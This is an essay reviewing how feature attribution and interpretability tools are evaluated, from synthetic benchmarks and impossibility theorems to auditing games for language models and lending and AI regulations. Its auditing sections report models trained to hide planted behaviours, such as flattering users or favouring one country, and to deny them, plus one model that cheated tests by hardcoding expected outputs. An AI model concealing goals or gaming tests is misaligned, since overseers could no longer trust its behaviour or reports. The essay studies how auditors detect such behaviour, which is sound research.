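without its weakest directions. This strengthens the directions in which the network's output usually changes a lot and removes those in which it hardly changes.

Each synthetic task has 20 features and three classes. Each class has a formula, and the label is the class whose formula gives the highest value after noise is added. The linear task uses weighted sums of five features. The sparse task uses curved formulas such as sin(x₀) + x₁², and the interaction task uses products such as x₀x₁ + x₂. In the answer key, each feature's attribution is the slope of the winning formula with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean.

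The real datasets are Adult Income (45,222 people) and Credit Card Default (30,000 clients). They have no answer key, so Katakam used remove-and-retrain, which meant replacing up to half of the features with their averages, training new networks and recording their accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation with the answer key for the synthetic tasks (higher is better) and the area under the accuracy curve for the real datasets (lower is better).

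| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |

LIME's results differ sharply even between the synthetic tasks. On the linear task, it was best at finding the five most important features, with a precision of 0.915 against 0.895 for AGOP-IxG. On the interaction task, it came last, with a rank correlation of 0.230. LIME fits a linear model, so the linear task suits it, and a tester who ran only that task would have greatly overestimated it.

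On the real data, all the methods scored within 0.010 of one another. AGOP-IxG, which had the highest rank correlation on every synthetic task, came last on Adult Income and third on Credit Card Default, where LIME came first. The rank correlation between the method rankings on the two real datasets is −0.5, so no synthetic test could have predicted both.

This is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks, because Katakam changed the measure along with the data. The synthetic score evaluates the attributions for each case separately, while remove-and-retrain averages them over the training set and evaluates the resulting global ranking. Katakam says this difference explains AGOP-IxG's drop. That may be right, but the experiment can't test it, and it is the explanation most favourable to the method's inventor.

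We can learn little about any of the methods from the real-data results. Dividing the areas by 0.5 gives average accuracies of 79–80% on Adult Income, compared with 81.5% before anything was removed, and 75–77% on Credit Card Default, compared with 77.4%. Katakam concludes that all five methods found comparably important features, but there was no random ranking for comparison, so they might all be little better than chance. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide on Credit Card Default because about 78% of the clients did not default, so predicting "no default" for everyone would have been more accurate than the original network.

 

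The synthetic scores also have a weakness, because the answer key describes the formulas and not the trained networks. A low score may therefore not be the method's fault, as *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) warns. Katakam's networks probably depart from the formulas. On the sparse and interaction tasks, they got every training example right, including those with noisy labels, but only about 85% of new ones. This usually means that a network has memorised some of the noise, and it may have used irrelevant features to do so. On the sparse task, AGOP-IxG gave those features 24% of its attribution and SHAP gave them 41%. AGOP-IxG scores better against the key, but if the network used the irrelevant features, SHAP could be closer to the truth.

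### When the measure stays the same

A fairer test of transfer changes the data and the model but keeps the measure the same. Liu and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their published results allow it. They built a simulated copy of a wine-rating dataset by drawing normally distributed features with the same correlations as the real ones and rating each simulated wine based on the most similar real wines. They calculated exact Shapley values for this dataset and for their more abstract ones.

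Six attribution methods and random attributions were scored on a neural network trained on abstract data and on a decision tree trained on simulated wine data. Scoring by agreement with the exact Shapley values gave almost the same order in both settings, with a rank correlation of 0.96. SHAPR came first, followed by SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, and only the bottom two places changed. When the scoring used remove-and-retrain instead, the rank correlation between the two settings was only about 0.2.

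A method's accuracy at estimating a fixed quantity can thus carry over to a different kind of model and dataset. However, both datasets had bell-curve features. Nobody can run the same check on the real wines, because calculating the exact values requires knowing the formulas behind the features. Liu and colleagues compared explanations from models trained on the simulated wines with those from models trained on the real ones. They found small differences and took this as a sign that the simulated data are a good proxy for the real data. But a method that made the same mistake on both would also show a small difference.

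### The ranking depends on the network and the pictures

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ran the largest of these comparisons. They ranked eight attribution methods on image networks with six architectures and on four datasets (satellite images, food, everyday objects and places). They measured how fast accuracy fell as they removed pixels, once from the highest attribution score down and once from the lowest up. Not every network was paired with every dataset, so this made 26 test cases.

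Two rankings counted as strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8. Only 2 of 18 pairs met this threshold when just the architecture changed, and 5 of 18 did when just the dataset changed. LRP, for example, came last on one network trained on pictures of everyday objects but did much better on two others trained on the same pictures.

The rankings also diverged when Duan and colleagues changed only the order of removal. None of the nine pairs was strongly correlated. The network, the pictures and the attribution maps were identical, so this disagreement must come from the measure. Part of the disagreement between architectures and datasets probably comes from the measure too, so the study doesn't prove that a method can be faithful on one network and unfaithful on another. But it does show that a developer can't expect a ranking from one network and dataset to hold elsewhere.

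Rankings did hold across checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different stages of training. For a network trained on satellite images, the ranking after 200 rounds of training was nearly the same as after 100 or 150. An auditor who has tested several methods on one version of a model therefore has some reason to expect the same order on a later version from the same training run. A network retrained from scratch could differ more.

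Duan and colleagues combined all 26 rankings into a leaderboard, with gradient times input first, Integrated Gradients second and deconvolution last. The scores are in log-odds, so the gap of 0.25 between the top two means that gradient times input would beat Integrated Gradients in about 56% of test cases. An auditor therefore has good reason to avoid deconvolution but hardly any reason to prefer gradient times input to Integrated Gradients. Gradient times input also gives zero credit to the only feature of the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, so a method with a good average can still fail on a very simple case.

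There seems to be no direct replication of this study. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later experiment in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They kept the network and dataset the same and compared the dataset's two classes. Each input was a series of 150 noisy measurements with a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random position. The classes differed only in how strong or how long the pattern was.

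The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion located the stronger or longer pattern better than the weaker or shorter one in seven of eight datasets. A perturbation metric often contradicted the answer key about which class had the better attributions, and the two measures were only weakly correlated. Baer and colleagues conclude that the methods work better for one class. Another possibility is that the networks detected only the stronger pattern and output the other class when it was absent, in which case attributions should not have highlighted the weaker pattern. Either way, an average across classes can hide a large difference between them, so a lender that mainly has to explain refusals should test the methods on refusals separately.

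### Why one score cannot settle the question

The experiments don't show whether better methods or better tests would solve the problem. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that they would not for some questions and a large family of methods. The reason can be seen even in a model with a single feature.

Suppose a loan model uses only income x, in thousands of euros, and the reference income is 50. With only one feature there is only one score, and completeness makes it equal to the whole difference in output from the reference:

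φ = f(x) − f(50)

An applicant with an income of 40 wants to know whether earning a little more would raise their score. One model, f(x) = x, gives 40 points at an income of 40 and 50 points at an income of 50. A second model gives the same points at those two incomes, but its score falls from 40 to 35 as income rises from 40 to 45, then climbs to 50 as income reaches 50.

The attribution is 40 − 50 = −10 for both models, but earning 45 would add 5 points under the first and subtract 5 under the second. No rule for interpreting the attribution can be right about both models, because it receives the same number each time. If a rule outputs "yes, it would help" with probability p, it is right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy across the two is 1/2, the same as a coin flip.

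The score of −10 is still correct as a comparison between the applicant's result and that of somebody who earns 50, but it is a mistake to read it as advice about what happens between 40 and 45.

### Assumptions and proof

The general theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. For Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP, linearity means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the audit question concerns the model's behaviour in some region around the input, that the reference values lie outside that region, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the region with different behaviour outside it. Neural networks easily meet this last condition.

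Let the sensitivity of a rule be its lowest chance of detecting the behaviour in any model that has it, and let its specificity be its lowest chance of correctly denying the behaviour in any model that lacks it. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Guessing "yes" at random with probability p gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which already reaches this limit.

The proof generalises the two loan models. It starts with one model that has the behaviour near the input and another that lacks it. The right answer depends only on what the models do near the input, so one can raise or lower their outputs at the distant reference values without changing it. Because of completeness, changing those outputs changes the attributions. Linearity allows the adjustment to be made one feature at a time, until both models have identical attributions. Any rule that uses only the attributions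 must then treat the two models alike, so its chance of being right about one and its chance of being right about the other add up to 1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies this to three common reasons for an audit: describing a model's local behaviour, identifying spurious features, and providing recourse (telling people what they could change to get a different decision).

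The theorem also helps explain why success on simple tests may not carry over. If the loan model is a straight line with slope w, the attribution is w · (x − 50), and dividing by x − 50 gives w, which shows whether income helps. A method would pass every test of this kind on weighted sums. The same inference fails once the model can be nonlinear, even though the method and its software have not changed.

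### How much the theorem rules out

Sensitivity and specificity describe the worst model in the class, so the theorem does not mean that SHAP is wrong half the time on the models banks use. A bank may have forced its model's output to rise with income everywhere, which would rule out the second loan model. Measuring how often trained models behave like that one would help estimate the share of unfit methods that pass.

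The theorem does not cover linear models, very small changes, the observational version of SHAP, or methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient. At an income of 40, the gradient is +1 for the first loan model and −1 for the second, so it gives the right direction for a tiny raise. Whether it also does so for a raise of 5 or 10 depends on how quickly the slope can change.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study which limits on a model make its explanations informative. They start with all the models an auditor considers possible and keep those that give the same output as the model being explained on a given input. They then keep only those that also have the same explanation for that input. The explanation is informative if the second step makes the set less complex, meaning that the models in it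 are less able to fit random labels.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the model's slope and curvature are small, and SHAP becomes informative for trees with few levels. The income example shows why curvature matters. If the slope at 40 is 1 and can change by at most c for each additional thousand euros, a raise of 5 adds at least

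1 · 5 − c · 5² / 2

points. With c = 0.1 this is 3.75, so the raise is certain to help. With c = 1 it is −7.5, and the gradient settles nothing.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such limits, or show that an explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of the input. They go too far in calling ordinary explanations of complex models meaningless. Training tends to produce certain kinds of model rather than arbitrary functions, and an explanation may be a good guide to those kinds. But a test cannot show whether it is if the model tested is a shallow tree or a weighted sum, where these guarantees are easiest to get.

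### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the end task first and then running the model on inputs chosen for that task. In the income example, an auditor could try incomes of 41, 42 and so on up to 50. The first loan model's output would rise at every step and the second's would fall for the first five, so ten runs would distinguish two models that have the same attribution.

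One of their examples needs about 20,000 runs. Exact SHAP values for one applicant with ten features and 100 background rows take more, roughly 100,000 (1,024 × 100). Many questions need far fewer runs. If at least 1% of the income changes that interest the auditor would lower the applicant's score, 300 random trials have a 95% chance of finding one.

Direct queries also have limits. Changing income alone may create an impossible applicant, for example if the form also asks for the debt-to-income ratio. The tested values can miss a narrow dip in the score. The auditor also has to know what to test. With 20 features, they can test each one in 6,000 runs, at 300 per feature, and testing all 190 pairs takes 57,000 runs.

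An auditor cannot try every combination of pixels in a 50,000-pixel photograph or of words in a long document. An attribution method could help by suggesting where to look, even if many of its suggestions are wrong, because the auditor can check each one by editing the input and running the model again. A test for this use should count how many runs the auditor needs to find the problem, both with and without the attributions.

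## Do tools that pass on planted behaviour help with real audits?

A faithful attribution is useful to an auditor only if the auditor reaches better conclusions with it than without it. Researchers can measure this by giving people or AI auditors the same task with and without the tool. Most such studies of feature attribution ask people to check single predictions. For language models, most of the evidence concerns tools that read a model's internal state instead of scoring its inputs.

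### Heatmaps and human judgement

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image network had labelled pictures correctly. About half worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, and the rest on dog breeds. Everyone saw the picture, the network's label and its confidence. Most people also saw one kind of explanation, such as a Grad-CAM map or a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the network's confidence. As a control, some people saw a map from a program that highlights whatever object stands out, without using the network. Others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label. The table shows how often people were right.

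| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object map that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, and similar training pictures helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the training pictures than with the confidence score alone. The network was wrong on two thirds of the pictures in the study, half of which the researchers had altered to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on dog breeds.

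The maps did better when Nguyen and colleagues used only unaltered pictures and weighted them by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, people with only the confidence score were then right 84.8% of the time, and people with a map were right about 87–89% of the time. But the map that ignores the network also fell in this range, so the gain doesn't show that people learned anything about the network. The maps may have helped just by pointing out the main object.

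Technical scores hardly predicted which maps would help. Nguyen and colleagues used three common scores that measure how well a map matches a hand-drawn box around the object. The scores' correlations with human accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. These scores measure plausibility, so the result doesn't show whether tests with known answers would predict usefulness better. It also covers only pictures that the network labelled correctly, while an auditor mostly cares about the ones it got wrong.

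In a smaller study, five machine learning researchers who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and six who used similar training pictures were right 76.7% of the time. Even if every judgement were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, so I would not conclude much from it.

Nguyen and colleagues left out the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because their maps had proved too noisy for people to use in a pilot study. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did comparatively well in several of the tests with answer keys, so a method can pass such tests and still produce maps that people can't use.

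Attributions have helped people more with other kinds of data. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which attributions improved people's judgements of fake reviews and of patients' risk of low blood oxygen. They also cite a study on house prices in which attributions helped little and sometimes did harm. In another study they cite, explanations improved decisions because people accepted more of the model's answers, whether or not those answers were right. This improves accuracy when the model is usually right, but an auditor needs to notice when it is wrong.

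### Fraud analysts and random explanations

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) reports two experiments in which people judged the correctness of a model's alerts with and without a SHAP explanation. The explanations made no significant difference to their performance, although their reasoning suggested that the explanations influenced how they decided. A study needs many decisions to rule out a useful effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, it needs about 1,250 decisions with the explanation and as many without.

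Two later studies used professional tasks. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) uses an online retailer's fraud prevention system, where analysts accept or decline payments that the deployed model is unsure about. The analysts can see the transaction data, the model's risk score and an explanation. If a study only showed them all three together, it would be impossible to tell whether an improvement came from the score or the explanation.

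*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) compares how analysts perform with the data alone, with the data and the model's score, and with the data, the score and an explanation from a method such as LIME or TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees. It also includes explanations made of randomly chosen features. This control is important because any explanation might prompt an analyst to look at the data again, whatever it highlights. If analysts do equally well with random features, any improvement can't be credited to the attribution method. Only three analysts took part, so the experiment would be a weak guide to how other analysts would perform, even with thousands of transactions.

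### Is attribution better than looking at examples?

An auditor might learn as much without attribution, by sorting the test inputs by the model's output and looking for what each group has in common. In that case, even a perfectly faithful attribution method would add nothing.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with 720 small language models. They trained each model to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule, which was a decision tree that used one to four of ten named fields. Some models also learned to explain their answers truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest had no training in explanation.

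An AI system then saw ten random inputs with the model's answers, wrote down the rule it suspected, and used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. In some runs it also received one tool's output for the same ten inputs. The tools included two attribution methods, the gradient and relevance patching (RelP), which passes scores back from the output to the input fields. They also included two tools of other kinds, the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's state into words, and sparse autoencoders, which split that state into patterns with short labels.

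The table gives the percentage of correct predictions and an F1 score for naming the right fields.

| Added to the ten examples | Predictions, no explanation | Predictions, false explanation | Fields, no explanation | Fields, false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 64.2 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 65.1 |
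| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 56.2 |
| No tool, vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 70.7 |

Attribution improved the predictions by 3 to 5 points, while the tools that read internal states made almost no difference. When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, asking them worked best, with 81.8% correct predictions compared with 79.4% for RelP.

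The last row comes from a simple program that collects decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. Without attribution, it predicted about as well as the AI system with gradients, so part of the gain from attribution may only make up for the system's poor use of the examples. However, the program had an advantage because its design assumed, correctly, that the rule was a decision tree.

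Attribution did much better at identifying the fields. In the models without explanations, RelP scored 78.4, compared with 68.0 for the voting program and 61.6 for the AI system with examples alone. This result is the best evidence here that attribution can add something to a set of examples. An auditor has a similar task when checking whether a loan model uses postcode.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

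gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the examples, the model's own explanation and the new input give. A gain of 5 points requires I to be at least 0.005, which is about 0.7% of the information in a coin flip. If the tool only repeats what the examples show, I is zero and the tool cannot help.

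The comparison still favours attribution because it is limited to ten random examples. RelP's lead was about 10 points with three examples and shrank as the number of examples grew. An auditor who can compute gradients has the model and can run it on as many inputs as they like. They could also choose the inputs, for example by changing one field at a time. Zhong and colleagues did not test this, and name it as a next step.

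### Auditing games for language models

In an auditing game, someone trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. These models are called model organisms, after the animals biologists study in place of humans. Researchers often use these games to test tools that read a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output. These tools don't produce input attributions, so the results don't apply directly to SHAP or Grad-CAM. But their developers also have to show that success on planted cases predicts success on real ones.

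In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained one pair of models on conversations that showed it and another pair on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger one for the other.

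The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and sometimes had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings of texts for the audited model to continue, and did not look inside the audited model.

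The tools that used the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average on models given the stronger training. The agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs when it used a tool that altered the model's activations to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

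Even accurate evidence did not always help the agent. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed patterns related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

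AuditBench doesn't measure how often a tool leads to a false accusation. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and an agent that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones still succeeds. A fair comparison for audits would include models without any planted behaviour and count wrong guesses against the agent.

### Does it matter how the behaviour got there?

The differences within AuditBench could have arisen because some training methods produce stronger behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to train small language models to believe false facts about baking cakes, prefer Italian food or mention submarines in military contexts. Within each group, they adjusted the training until nearly all the models showed the behaviour about equally often.

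The tools' success still varied widely. The training method that made a behaviour easiest to find often differed between tools, behaviours and base models. Training on the same data in a different order usually changed little, although the researchers checked this only for the cake facts. Mixing in unrelated training data, which should make a behaviour harder to spot, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), mixing in this data lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

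Some of the more realistic ways of planting a behaviour made it much harder to identify. One worked the behaviour into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards. Another, distillation, needed fewer resources and trained a fresh model on answers written by a model that already had the behaviour. An AI investigator using activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in distilled ones.

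Szablewski and colleagues suspect that ordinary training leaves traces of its unnatural data in the model, and that a distilled model lacks these traces. Most of the successes also required a comparison with a model that didn't have the behaviour, and auditors rarely have such a model.

Planted behaviour may sometimes be harder to find than it should be, rather than easier. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that training a model to have a planted behaviour can damage its other abilities. They retrained 80 of the Pando models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens's ability to reveal the rule improved most in the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. Across 19 of the lottery models, its performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test.

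The logit lens may therefore have done badly in Pando partly because the models were damaged. Realistic training made behaviours harder to find in one study, and undamaged models made them easier to find in the other, so a tester can't predict the result of a real audit by just lowering the score on planted behaviour. Both studies used small models and harmless or artificial behaviours, and the second rests largely on correlations. Still, a pass on models from only one training method doesn't show that a tool will work on models trained in other ways.

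### CHIVE and behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid planting anything. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary language models and finds out by experiment what affects it. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. An AI investigator reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
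3. The investigator edits the prompt in different ways, collects 30 new answers for each edit, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate AI judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). When called with 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b without changing the calculation, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so it had apparently relied on the parameter names.

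Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and dropped claims where the change fell in between.

The gap guards against chance differences. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, the two rates will still differ by more than 15 percentage points about a quarter of the time, but almost never by 50. The false claims are also not easy to dismiss, because the investigator thought each of those edits was promising enough to try.

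A second AI system, the predictor, read the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped in earlier auditing games.

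The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim higher than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
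| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini perform much worse. The tools also did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, though the comparison of three predictors covers only Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues tried varying the number of tool calls and having another AI system spend a night improving the instructions, but neither helped.

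### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the loss and the gain roughly cancelled out.

One case shows how a tool can mislead. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch usually set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. From the conversation alone, the predictor noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else and gave a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would matter. The autoencoder's descriptions then mentioned famous streamers, which made it seem that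 the name came from Gemma's knowledge of them, and the predictor wrongly lowered the probability to 0.32.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but hardly ever the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims.

They think this explains the contrast with auditing games. A planted behaviour often leaves an anomaly, a concept that is active inside the model although nothing in the prompt accounts for it. If a model is hiding a secret word, the auditor can look for a word that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. Planted watermarks stand out in a similar way. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

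The explanation is plausible, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds, because sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on average in AuditBench even for planted behaviour. The tasks also differ. In an auditing game, the auditor tries to find out what a model is hiding, while the task in CHIVE is to determine whether a particular edit would change a behaviour the auditor has already seen.

Some researchers value these tools mainly for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had done this. They described each behaviour to two older language models without revealing the cause and asked for five guesses. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers,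 but the result suggests that a tool should have to beat a language model's guesses.

### What CHIVE leaves open

CHIVE allowed only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Nobody knows how well a perfect read-only tool could do, since some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

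The task also stands in for harder ones. Anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, so predicting the result has no practical value in itself. Karvonen and colleagues want to know whether the tools can be trusted where no clean edit exists, for example when an auditor suspects that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test without saying so. Failure on the easier task is evidence that a tool can't be trusted in such cases, but not proof.

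The choice of cases may favour the conversation-only predictor. An AI system found the behaviours by reading answers and thought of the edits by reading prompts, so the claims mostly concern causes that are visible in the text. The data is unlikely to include causes that no reader would suspect, which are the ones an internal tool could be most useful for finding.

CHIVE did not test feature attribution either, although a score for each word of the prompt is meant to supply what the descriptions lacked, a link between part of the input and the output. Pando gives some reason for hope, since its gradient scores followed the fields that the rule used, while the logit lens mostly reflected which field it was applied to. Gradients did badly on words elsewhere, though. In XAI-Units, for example, Integrated Gradients missed the trigger word. Running gradient attribution on CHIVE's published claims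 would take little effort and would be the first test of it on natural behaviour in this line of work.

An attribution method would also have to improve on experiments alone. A thorough CHIVE investigation involves roughly 10 to 15 edits and costs about $1.90 for the AI investigator and judges, plus the cost of running the audited model. When an auditor has already noticed a behaviour, an attribution method is worth using only if it finds causes that such edits miss or reduces the number of edits needed.

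## What do existing checklists, standards and laws ask for?

Laws and standards mostly concern the model and the information people receive about it. A few require explanations to be accurate, but none discussed here lists cases that an explanation method must get right before anyone relies on it. Researchers have proposed more detailed rules, but these are voluntary.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

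US credit law comes closest to requiring faithfulness. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. According to its official commentary, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that gives a plausible but false reason therefore breaks the rule.

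The commentary gives two examples of acceptable methods for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system, but it does not require either. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Under both methods, the main reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

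For a weighted sum, these comparisons are contribution scores with two different reference inputs, and they can yield different reasons. The refused applicant from the first section has an income of 40, a debt of 16 and an address in the district. We assume that a quarter of each comparison group lives in the district.

| Comparison group | Its average income | Its average debt | Score for income | Score for debt | Score for address |
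|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants just above the pass mark | 48 | 20 | −8 | +8 | −6 |
| All applicants | 43 | 17 | −3 | +2 | −6 |

The main reason is income in the first comparison and the address in the second. Both answers follow the commentary, so a tester would need to know which comparison the lender used before marking either one wrong.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that lenders who use after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to "validate the accuracy of those approximations". The circular does not describe how to do this, and no other legal text in this section expressly requires lenders or others to validate the explanation method. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the circular's status before relying on it. Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons whether or not the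 circular is still in effect.

### Guidance on bank models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance that shaped how US banks check their models. It asks banks to examine whether a model's design is sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. It does not mention feature attribution.

A bank could still reasonably apply the guidance to SHAP. SR 11-7 defines a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to "process input data into quantitative estimates", and SHAP fits that definition. The bank would then have to validate SHAP as well as the loan model, but would have to choose the tests itself. Supervisors can replace such guidance without a change in the law, so the bank also needs to check which version applies at the time of its audit.

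### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as banks. Article 15 requires the system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and the provider to declare the accuracy measures. This refers to the system's accuracy, so a provider could declare how often a loan model is right without checking its explanations.

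Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. An explanation that is wrong about why the model produced its output would hardly serve this purpose, but the article does not specify how to check for such errors.

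The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It may therefore apply before the duties that would help a lender provide an explanation.

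### Medical devices and the ISO specification

In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration and its counterparts in Canada and the UK published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, developers should communicate a device's intended use, its performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. The principles define explainability by how well a person can understand that logic, but a heatmap could be easy to understand and still be unfaithful to it.

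ISO/IEC TS 6254 is a voluntary technical specification from 2025 specifically on explainability. According to its scope statement, it "describes approaches and methods that can be used to achieve explainability objectives". An organisation could use it to choose a method, but the scope statement mentions no test that the method must pass.

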